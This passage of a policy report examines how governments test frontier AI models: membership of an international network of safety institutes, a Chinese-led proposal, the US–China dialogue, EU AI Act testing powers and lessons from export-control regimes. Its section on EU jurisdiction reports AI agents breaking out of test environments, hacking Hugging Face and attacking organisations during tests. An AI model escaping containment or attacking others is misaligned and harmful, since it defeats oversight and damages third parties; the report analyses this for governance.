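Kenya is the only developing country in the Network. Its seat lets it help write the common testing method, but as of May 2026 had not given it access to Anthropic's Mythos. India is not a member, although it has an institute and hosted the February 2026 AI summit where the members planned to meet. A seat would give India a say in how others test the models that Indians use, but wouldn't by itself give Indian testers a model to examine.

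There are scientific reasons, as well as reasons of fairness, to admit more such countries. The members agree that safeguards can work differently in different languages. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and testers in London can't easily judge whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English gives a disguised answer in Tamil. More members would also increase the pressure to decide which cheap tests are good enough, a question that a rich institute can leave open.

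In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, a forum based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, the longest recent statement of the case from a Chinese institution. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The contributors came from Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent; from the industry ministry's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology; and from foreign organisations including the British Standards Institution and Smart Africa. The writers stress that they don't speak for any country or institution, so their proposals aren't official Chinese policy.

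The paper starts from much the same problem as the Network. The same model can look more or less dangerous depending on how testers classify risks and which tasks they set, and without comparable conditions a result is of limited use to other countries. The paper proposes that countries first exchange methods and test models together, and only then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". Countries would agree on how to describe risks, test conditions and findings. Together they would develop test questions and try to break safeguards under controlled conditions. The paper suggests focusing early on agents, fraud and cyberattacks, critical systems and biosecurity, and it leaves out military uses.

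This order is sensible because a government that has taken part in a joint test knows how its partner works and has better grounds for accepting the partner's next result without repeating the test.

The writers also assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Most did fairly well on institutions and worse on technical testing and on checking that companies keep their promises. They therefore want more experienced countries to share tools, training and cases, along with low-cost materials in local languages that people can maintain themselves. Only three of the 24 countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) were in the lower-income group, so the assessment provides little evidence about the countries that would need this help most.

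Even if the Network invited China, the Chinese government might prefer a different body. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in September 2026 that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Network, by contrast, is a group of ten coordinated by Britain. It is also hard to see how the United States could take part "to counter authoritarian influence" and still agree to admit China, so the members may have to choose between the two leading AI powers.

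### Why rivals find it hard to test together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives technical reasons for caution. It considers whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let someone do harm, such as by planting a backdoor. On these grounds, it concludes that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on evaluation and shared infrastructure than on verification or protocols.

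Protocols, such as agreed safety practices or a common definition of an incident, mostly record what all sides already know, so nobody needs to hand over a model or explain a weapon. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, and the parties can limit what an inspector sees. One comparison is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Verification still has dangers, since an inspector may notice how a data centre's security works.

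Evaluation is meant to find out what testers don't yet know, which makes it harder to set limits in advance. To measure the most a model can do, testers need good elicitation techniques, and the same techniques can make a rival's models more useful. For example, researchers discovered that telling models to "think step by step" improved their performance on many tasks. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress. If the test concerns cyberattacks, testers may have to reveal what they know about attacking or defending real systems. A full joint test may also require access to the other side's model and testing systems, which a hostile partner could tamper with.

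These are the authors' judgements about risk, and they didn't try to weigh the benefits. They don't conclude that rivals should avoid testing together. They think cooperation would be much safer on tests for false or biased content, on the reliability of test methods, and on general testing software such as Inspect.

Experts from different countries can discuss even military testing. CNAS (2024), from a think tank in Washington, describes a document on how to test and evaluate military AI that came out of nearly two years of talks among academics and former officials from the United States, China and other countries. But the participants only discussed practices, which Bucknall and colleagues would class as protocols, and didn't test a weapon together.

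By the same standard, much of what the Network has published is safe to share with China. The July guidance is public and leaves out the most sensitive kinds of test, so a Chinese institute could adopt it now without joining. The Chinese-led report's first step, exchanging methods, would also be fairly easy. But its proposals for joint attempts to break safeguards and for early work on biosecurity raise the problems that Bucknall and colleagues describe. Open-weight models might be a starting point, because American and Chinese testers could test the same model and compare scores, though they would still have to decide how much to reveal about their elicitation.

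### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have chosen not to begin with joint tests. They held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that their officials had discussed AI again during trade talks. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Washington later that week.

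*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The Chinese foreign ministry gave a similar account, reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. It said the governments will discuss the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The ministry said it respected the American choice of words, but Guo kept calling the talks an "artificial intelligence" dialogue.

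The announced terms don't include joint testing or access to each other's models. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Experts who spoke to Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, had modest expectations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

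The incident channel still needs much work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. One trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Triolo thought the channel would need technical staff, who could work through existing AI safety institutions. American and Chinese testers might then be in regular contact about incidents well before either government was ready to accept the other's test results.

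## The case for each country testing models itself

Allies can also doubt each other's tests without thinking that British or American testers are dishonest. People who want every country to test models for itself argue that a government is responsible for its own people's safety, and that another government's testers have different priorities, keep some results secret and may one day stop sharing altogether.

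### Why a foreign test may not be enough

Testers look first for threats to their own country. CAISI's mandate focuses on American national security, and the US framework of August 2026 covers only hacking. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the broader European law requires developers of the most advanced models to address weapons, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A European official would learn nothing about manipulation or rights from an American report on hacking, even if it were complete and accurate.

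Foreign testers may also miss problems specific to one country. A British tester has little reason to test whether a model can attack Estonia's digital identity system or whether its safeguards work in Estonian. Laws also differ. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States, so a chatbot that writes it on request is a legal problem only in Germany.

A country that relies on another's tests may also not get to see the results. Britain has promised its unpublished results only to "allies", and the White House was able to tell CAISI to stop publishing. Finally, cooperation can end. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, which showed that it was willing to restrict foreign users' access to a company's models.

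If a foreign report leaves out a language or subject, a government can fill the gap with a few tests of its own. Secrecy or lost access may leave it with no report to add to, so these two worries make the stronger case for a full testing body. They matter most to countries that aren't allied with the United States and Britain.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union is the only member of the Network known to have a legal power to demand a frontier model for testing. The power comes from the EU's 2024 AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, applies the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The rules have bound developers since 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

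The AI Office normally starts by asking a developer for documents and other information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this as the basis of enforcement, since officials can't judge whether a company is complying without knowing what its model can do and how the company trained it.

If the answers aren't enough, the office can test the model itself. *Article 92*, the European Commission's page with the current text of the law, also allows testing to investigate a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the EU's panel of independent scientists. In either case, the office must first consult a board of the member states.

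The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's source code, its trained parameters and access to the computers that host it. They can also ask for every level of access the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the test, and the Commission can make it switch off any logs of what the testers do. With those logs, the developer could read the test questions and train the model on them, or work out what the regulator suspects.

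The Commission can also appoint outside experts to run the test. It must consider their ties to developers, including any contracts in at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to an expert who isn't independent. The regulation's criteria cover independence and the protection of secrets, not nationality, so the Commission's "own testing" doesn't require European testers.

After a test, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer that refuses access risks a fine, and fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market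 before opening formal proceedings.

### Does the law reach unreleased models?

On paper, the EU AI Office can ask for more than any other tester in the Network. But Article 92 doesn't provide for routine testing of every new model before release, which is the aim of UK AISI's voluntary agreements. The AI Office must first have one of the article's two grounds, and it is disputed whether the Act applies at all while a company is still testing a model internally.

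The dispute began with accidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, says that the EU's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Some legal experts therefore think the Act doesn't cover these incidents.

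A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If courts accept that reading, the Commission can act after a serious escape. It still couldn't require a company to show it an ordinary unreleased model, and being barred from the EU market is a weaker threat to a company that never sells a model there.

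### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the office, dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

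In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the accidents, and on 6 November it asked further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had been reporting incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said officials had learned of some cases from the press and that companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

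On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had apparently not yet used them to test either company's models.

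One reason may be that the Commission is still preparing. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, says the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluations has 36 staff, compared with more than 100 technical staff at UK AISI. A few days later the EU announced 38 more staff for the AI Office, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, though some of them may not test models.

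The caution may also be deliberate. Officials are supposed to ask before they test, and a company could easily challenge a badly run first evaluation in court. Others want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, for example about computing power and test results.

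### Outside evaluators and the code of practice

Outsiders hired by the developers will probably do much of Europe's testing. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, developers of the riskiest models should bring in independent external evaluators as well as test the models themselves. There are exceptions, for instance if a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

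Virkkunen described the use of outside experts as an obligation under the Act. That is roughly right for companies that signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta hadn't signed when enforcement began and could try to show compliance another way.

The code also leaves open who counts as qualified. In an earlier workshop invitation, the European Commission said the AI Office was still working with outside experts on requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications. Its later *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites proposals on "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access much like an employee's. The questions for the workshop in January 2027 include who should grade the evaluators, what they may publish and when a company may delay or redact a report.

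Evaluators embedded in the companies would help with the problem Virkkunen described. The summer's accidents happened during the companies' own tests, so a regulator examining only released models wouldn't have seen them. Hungary has proposed that the EU put its own safety teams inside the companies, according to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*.

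Martino Lena doubts that access is enough, though. Developers still partly decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without telling companies how to choose. Testing at home therefore doesn't guarantee independence. A European official who runs an American company's test and applies that company's threshold for danger has checked the company's results but hasn't made a separate judgment about the risk.

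### Testing bodies in other countries

Most other governments' institutes lack comparable powers. France's, set up in early 2025, brings together existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the national measurement laboratory. This gives it specialists in secure software and testing methods without paying to build a large new agency. As an EU member, France can also benefit from the Commission's powers, though the Commission decides when to use them.

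Japan's AI safety institute is part of a government agency for information technology. It has published guides on assessing AI systems and on attacking them to find weaknesses. Companies can apply these guides to their own products, which spreads good practice, but the guides don't give Japanese officials access to American models before release.

South Korea is closer to the European approach. Its institute belongs to a public electronics research centre, and its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess risks and report the results to the government. Because this is mainly a duty to report, Korean officials who doubt a report still need a way to examine the model.

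India's institute works through universities and other partners on subjects such as bias and deepfake detection, which a body devoted to national security in Washington or London might leave aside. Australia opened its AI security centre only in 2026.

An unreleased foreign model is harder to get. None of the four Network members among these five countries had Anthropic's Mythos in May 2026. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that even the EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait for a successor, Mythos 5, which it received three months after selected partners.

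### Own tests and own models

National testing and national AI models solve different problems, though politicians often talk about them as one project, usually under the word "sovereignty". If an American company or the US government cuts off a Kenyan hospital's chatbot, a testing body in Nairobi can't replace it, but a Kenyan model or a copy of an open-weight model on a Kenyan computer could.

A national model is much less help against misuse. Criminals who attack a French hospital can use whichever model is best at hacking, including a foreign one. France needs to know what that model can do even if every French office uses models from Mistral, the French developer. A government that has a national model but no testers also may not know how dangerous it is.

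Testing models also costs far less than developing them. Even Britain's well-funded institute costs a small fraction of the billions that a frontier company spends. Many countries could afford a modest testing body, even though very few could fund a competitive developer.

The two aims sometimes support each other. A government has more influence over a company on its own territory, which may help explain Britain's early access to models. Open-weight models serve both aims easily, because nobody can take back a copy and local testers can examine it as thoroughly as they like. But these models trail closed ones by some months in hacking ability, so a country that tested only open-weight models would learn about some dangers late.

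### The costs of testing alone

There aren't enough experts to staff a strong institute in every country. Even the EU, which can recruit from 27 member states, turned to British universities for senior advisers. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* names Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs its 60-member scientific panel, works at Cambridge. A smaller country that wants experts in both language models and pathogens will be competing with Britain, the EU and with the developers, which usually pay more.

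Repeated tests also take time that testers could spend on something new. If ten institutes each ask a model the same thousand questions about chemistry, the tenth adds little unless it suspects a mistake in the others' work. The developer also has to prepare access for ten groups and answer their questions, and each extra group with access to an unreleased model is another possible source of leaks.

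Some repetition is worthwhile because a second team with different methods can catch what the first missed. But this justifies two or three good tests, far fewer than one per country.

Even after hiring testers, a country without a law like the EU's still depends on developers to give it access to their models. A developer can refuse and lose little if the country is a small market. Passing a law helps only if companies care enough about the market to obey it, and it can bring political trouble. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different digital law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The EU can probably bear such a dispute more easily than Kenya or Singapore could.

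### Sharing the work

Countries can specialise rather than rely on one foreign institute or test everything at home. Two or three institutes with classified knowledge and large staffs could test whether each frontier model helps with weapons and cyberattacks. Others could cover languages, fraud or the software that runs local power grids, and every country would receive the results. Each country would still need a few people who can read the reports critically and spot-check an open-weight model.

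The EU already does something like this internally. Its 27 members let one office in Brussels oversee general-purpose models, while Help Net Security notes that national authorities supervise most other AI systems. France has kept its own institute, so pooling legal powers hasn't meant closing national laboratories. But unlike the Network's members, EU members share a law, a budget and a court where a French company can appeal a decision made in Brussels.

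A country that leaves one kind of test to others takes a risk. If Japan left cyberattack testing to Britain, it would need a promise that Britain would send the results promptly, including results that embarrassed a British or American company. The renewed agreement between Britain and Canada goes some way towards such a promise, but those two countries already share intelligence. Japan would need its own promise from Britain, and enough testers at home to manage if Britain broke it.

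## What export-control regimes show about security and cooperation

AI testing bodies are too new to show whether a security purpose makes countries cooperate more or less. Export controls, which require a government licence to sell sensitive goods or know-how abroad, have a much longer record. Western governments have coordinated theirs since 1949, mostly in the name of security, so there has been time to see which arrangements lasted and who resented them.

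### How a regime works

A country that controls its exports alone often achieves little. If the United States refuses to sell a machine tool to a foreign missile factory and Germany sells it a similar one, the factory gets its tool and only the American company loses. Supplier countries have therefore formed groups, called regimes, that agree on which items should need a licence. Brockmann and Héau describe the four main ones in *The multilateral export control regimes*.

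| Regime | Founded | What it covers | Members, end of 2023 | Russia | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | Nuclear material and technology | 48 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons | 43 | No | Since 2018 | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones that could carry such weapons | 35 | Yes | Since 2016 | No |
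| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use technology | 42 | Yes | Since 2017 | No |

When a member of an export-control regime wants to control a new kind of laser, its experts propose an entry for the common list, with a technical threshold such as beam power, and every other member has to agree. Each government then writes the entry into its own law, and companies apply to their own government for licences. A government that refuses a licence tells the other members, so that the buyer can't place the same order in another member country without that government knowing about the refusal.

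When one member of an export-control regime refuses an order, the others may still accept it, because their commitments to each other are political and have no legal force. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement share a control list and a good deal of information, but its founding text (1996) leaves every licence to the exporting country and states that one member's refusal doesn't oblige the rest to refuse.

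### CoCom and the Toshiba affair

The first regime was stricter. The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep arms and advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, according to The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026). Any member could block another member's sale of a listed item.

The worst quarrel over CoCom's rules came in 1987, when news broke that a subsidiary of Toshiba, the Japanese electronics company, had violated them by selling computer-controlled milling machines to the Soviet Union. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms maker, had supplied the controls. American officials believed that the sale helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and Congress imposed sanctions on both companies the next year. Many people in Japan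 suspected that American anger had as much to do with Japanese competition as with Soviet submarines.

Yet neither Japan nor Norway left CoCom, and Japan tightened its export laws. Both countries feared the Soviet navy and both relied on American protection, so it is hard to say whether agreement or dependence kept them in. CoCom ended soon after the Soviet Union did, which suggests that the common enemy mattered a great deal. Its 17 members began to negotiate a successor in November 1993, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, and closed CoCom the following year.

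### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, admitted former adversaries, including Russia, Poland and Hungary. It doesn't target any particular country. Its members try to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons anywhere in the world. But because the group decides by consensus, such a wide membership can only work while members broadly agree on what is dangerous.

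Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement stopped agreeing on new export controls when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia reportedly blocked American proposals to control certain quantum technologies, and the Dutch trade minister expected it to block controls on advanced chipmaking equipment too. The other members can't expel Russia, according to an analysis quoted by WorldECR (2024), because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and Russia would have to vote for its own removal.

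The other members worked around Russia's veto. In May 2025 the EU's member states committed to controlling items that Russia had blocked, and the EU then added quantum computers and very powerful chips to its own list. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes a further round in November 2026, covering more data-centre chips and the equipment to make them. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) cites an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, which found that the controls of the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and other partners have been largely harmonised since 2024.

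Wassenaar kept working on less contentious matters. According to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members updated control-list entries on lasers and cameras and removed some underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The arrangement also remained a useful forum. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that members discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing there before adopting them at home.

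The veto therefore damaged formal decisions more than cooperation among countries that already agreed. This is mildly encouraging for those who want China in the Network. The Network's guidance only advises testers, so if a new member refused to approve a chapter on cyberattacks, the others could publish it themselves and lose little.

### India outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device. Seven supplier countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to stop exports for civilian power from being used to make bombs. India had never signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and saw the group as directed against it. From 1992 the group's rules required buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors, which shut India out of most nuclear trade.

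Some Indians still cite this history, which shows how long a country can remember being left out. In Deccan Herald, the director of a technology centre at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argues that each refusal eventually pushed India to develop its own capability. The director was making the case for Indian AI models, and it is hard to know how far India would have got with foreign help.

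The United States later wanted India as a partner and lobbied the group heavily on its behalf. In 2008, the group exempted India from the inspection rule in return for inspectors' access to its civilian reactors. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted before agreeing. India had not reduced its weapons programme, so the exemption owed more to India's importance than to any finding about safety.

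India has since joined the other three regimes, and it chaired Wassenaar's annual meeting in 2023. It remains outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where any one member can block its admission. Exclusion didn't rule out later cooperation, but that cooperation took more than 30 years and a change in American interests.

### The Australia Group's narrow purpose

The Australia Group began after a 1984 United Nations investigation found that chemical weapons used in the Iran-Iraq war had been made with ingredients and equipment bought in several Western countries. The finding embarrassed those countries' governments, which had not wanted to help make chemical weapons. Their companies had sold the materials partly because the same chemicals go into ordinary products. Australia brought the supplier countries together in 1985.

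The group later extended its controls to biological weapons, and it can still agree on stricter rules. By 2026 it required a licence for machines that can make continuous DNA chains longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500. Governments with very different foreign policies can accept such a rule because hardly any of them would gain if more people could make a virus.

Another possible explanation for the Australia Group's success is that Russia isn't a member and so can't block decisions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group offers a rough comparison because it also has a narrow purpose but includes Russia. In 2023 it agreed several small changes to its lists but couldn't agree on a public statement. Focusing on a narrow danger seems to help even hostile members make technical decisions together, but Russia's absence probably explains some of the Australia Group's success.

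### American satellites after 1999

People who think security controls backfire often cite the American satellite industry. In 1996 the United States moved commercial satellites from its arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), to the Commerce Department's looser rules. Around that time two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed, and the manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped the Chinese find out why. American officials feared that the advice would also improve China's missiles. The government fined both companies heavily, and Congress put satellites back under ITAR from March 1999.

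The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) covered sales to France as well as to China. California manufacturers reported spending 400 to 500% more time and resources on compliance, according to TerraDaily. Stanford University dropped a plan to launch a student-built satellite on a Russian rocket because it would have had to register as an arms exporter, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported. American companies also complained that they could not get ITAR licences in time to meet foreign governments' bidding deadlines.

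In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite, which had no parts covered by US export rules. The main market was China, where operators had stopped buying satellites subject to US controls, according to The Space Review.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. The table gives the American share of the world satellite manufacturing market, except for the aerospace association's figure, which covers satellite sales. The figures come from Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) and *ITAR* (2008); Issue Number One, a news site at a New York journalism school; and Hoffner's *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020).

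| Whose figures | Earlier US share | Later US share |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Strategic and International Studies | 83% before 1999 | 50% by 2006 |
| US government study of 2007 | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05 |
| Satellite Industry Association | 61% in 2000 | 41% in 2005 |
| Aerospace industry association | 75% in 1995 | 25% in 2005 |

All four sources show a large fall, but we can't tell from them how much of it the rules caused. The State Department also blamed foreign competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. The trade press was on the industry's side, yet Via Satellite (2000) admitted that it might be impossible to say exactly how much of the decline came from stricter controls.

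Hoffner goes further and argues that the usual story is mostly wrong. His best evidence is that the American share recovered to 69% in 2013, when satellites were still under ITAR. He also points out that the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, at least three years after the order. Much of the revenue from 1996 to 1998 therefore came from satellites ordered under the earlier arms rules, so it is a poor measure of how the industry did without those rules. The dot-com crash also ruined several American satellite companies just after the arms rules returned.

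The ITAR-free satellites did less well than the advertising suggested. Thales Alenia Space, which took over Alcatel's business, had dropped the line by 2013. American investigators found that its most profitable model had all along contained controlled American parts for which the suppliers had neglected to get licences.

Hoffner's figures show that the lost American market share had begun to return by 2009, although William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Via Satellite (2011) that it was "permanently lost". The rules may still have done harm, since the American share might have been higher without them, as Hoffner accepts.

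Other evidence of harm doesn't depend on market share. In the 2007 government study, companies attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to licensing problems. That was 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1% of its total revenue. In a later survey, 257 respondents, or 22.5%, said that American controls had led foreign organisations to avoid American parts or design products without them. The respondents were companies that wanted looser rules, so they may have exaggerated. But Alcatel advertised a satellite as ITAR-free, presumably because some customers cared about avoiding the controls.

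The satellite export rules probably drove away some customers, especially those who dealt with China, but did less lasting damage to the industry than campaigners claimed. In 2014 the United States moved commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's rules but kept the ban on sales to China. It was able to ease the burden on allies without giving up the controls' security purpose.

### The hacking-tool rule of 2013

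The intrusion-software rule is closer to AI testing because it covered tools and knowledge that people also use to find and fix weaknesses. During the Arab Spring, people learned that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the other Wassenaar members to add such software to the common list (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

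The members defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They controlled the technology for developing intrusion software and the products that operate or communicate with it, such as the systems companies sell to police forces, but not the intrusion software itself.

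The word "technology" caused much of the trouble. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser often writes a short program to prove that an attacker could use it, and sends the program to the browser's maker. That program may count as technology for developing intrusion software. If the maker is abroad, she might need an export licence to warn it, and criminals who had found the same flaw could exploit it while she waited.

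In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed an even broader version. It would have covered commercial products for testing a network's defences and the sharing of exploits with foreign nationals, potentially even colleagues in the same American office. US law treats such sharing as an export (a "deemed export"). The proposal had no exception for research. Security companies including Symantec and FireEye objected, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The department withdrew the proposal after receiving many critical comments.

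That solved the problem only in the United States, because the common list hadn't changed and the EU already had the entry in its own rules. The American delegation, which by then included technical experts from the security industry, asked for narrower wording in December 2016. The other members didn't agree. A year later they accepted several changes:

- The entry now covers software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, where it used to cover anything specially designed to operate or communicate with it.
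- It exempts updates that a system's owner or operator has authorised.
- It exempts technology that people share in order to report a flaw or respond to an attack.

CyberScoop found that officials, companies and researchers broadly welcomed the result. Hinck was more cautious because the definition of intrusion software remained broad and might still cover legitimate products. The United States later wrote the exemptions into its own rule. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* describes that rule as complex enough to need extensive official guidance.

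Few people disagreed with the aim of keeping spy software from dictators, but the members wrote a poor definition, seemingly without enough advice from people who used such tools every day. The consensus rule then made the mistake slow to correct. A tester in London who finds a way past an American model's safeguards also has to send dangerous knowledge abroad quickly. If governments ever put such techniques under export controls, they would need to exempt testers like her from the start.

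### Chips and the three-tier rule

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the approach as a small yard with a high fence, meaning strict controls on a few technologies and open trade in the rest. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* discusses the policy as a forerunner of the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

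US restrictions often went beyond what the export-control regimes had agreed, but some allies still followed. The Netherlands introduced its own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, and the EU has since extended its list of controlled goods. Because the United States had pressed its allies to join, their decisions don't show how far they shared its reasons.

China, the target of the controls, responded with its own controls on critical minerals. SIPRI reports that China has also used export controls against European companies and, after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, against Japan. A control aimed at one rival can therefore harm third countries that had no say in it.

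The Biden administration had restricted exports to rivals, but in January 2025, in its last days, it issued a rule that sorted all countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy advanced chips fairly freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes couldn't buy them at all. Most countries fell in between and faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The rule also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models.

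The middle tier included India, Poland and Switzerland, as well as Kenya and Singapore, which had helped the United States found the Network two months earlier. The rule would therefore have limited chip sales to countries the United States was writing testing standards with. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply with most of it, so nobody knows whether it would have damaged the Network.

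### What helped and what hurt

Every regime described here had some security purpose, so they can't show how much countries would have cooperated without one. At most, comparing them shows which kinds of security arrangement held together better, but the cases are few and differ in many ways.

A shared danger seems to help export-control regimes most. CoCom survived the Toshiba affair while the Soviet threat lasted, and the Australia Group still tightens its list. Wassenaar struggled once a member was fighting a war that most of the others opposed. This fits the expectation that governments will accept foreign tests for weapons risks more readily than foreign tests of which country leads in AI.

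Countries also behave differently when they help write the control lists. India distrusted the regimes for decades and then joined three of them. China applied to three in the 2000s, but members doubted its record on weapons exports and the applications stalled. It now criticises the regimes at the United Nations and applies controls that go far beyond theirs. Membership might not have changed this, since much of China's policy responds to American controls. Some countries adopt a regime's list without being members. Israel's law automatically adopts Wassenaar's controls, and Kazakhstan has formally adopted the Australia Group's. A testing standard could likewise spread beyond the Network if countries find it useful.

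Sudden changes in export controls damage cooperation even among allies. A satellite buyer can plan around a strict rule, but not around a licence that might not arrive before the deadline. SIPRI criticises China for imposing and withdrawing controls at short notice, and the United States for using them as bargaining chips in trade talks. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department also reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings. The same department houses CAISI, so a foreign institute might reasonably wonder how long an American promise to share results would last.

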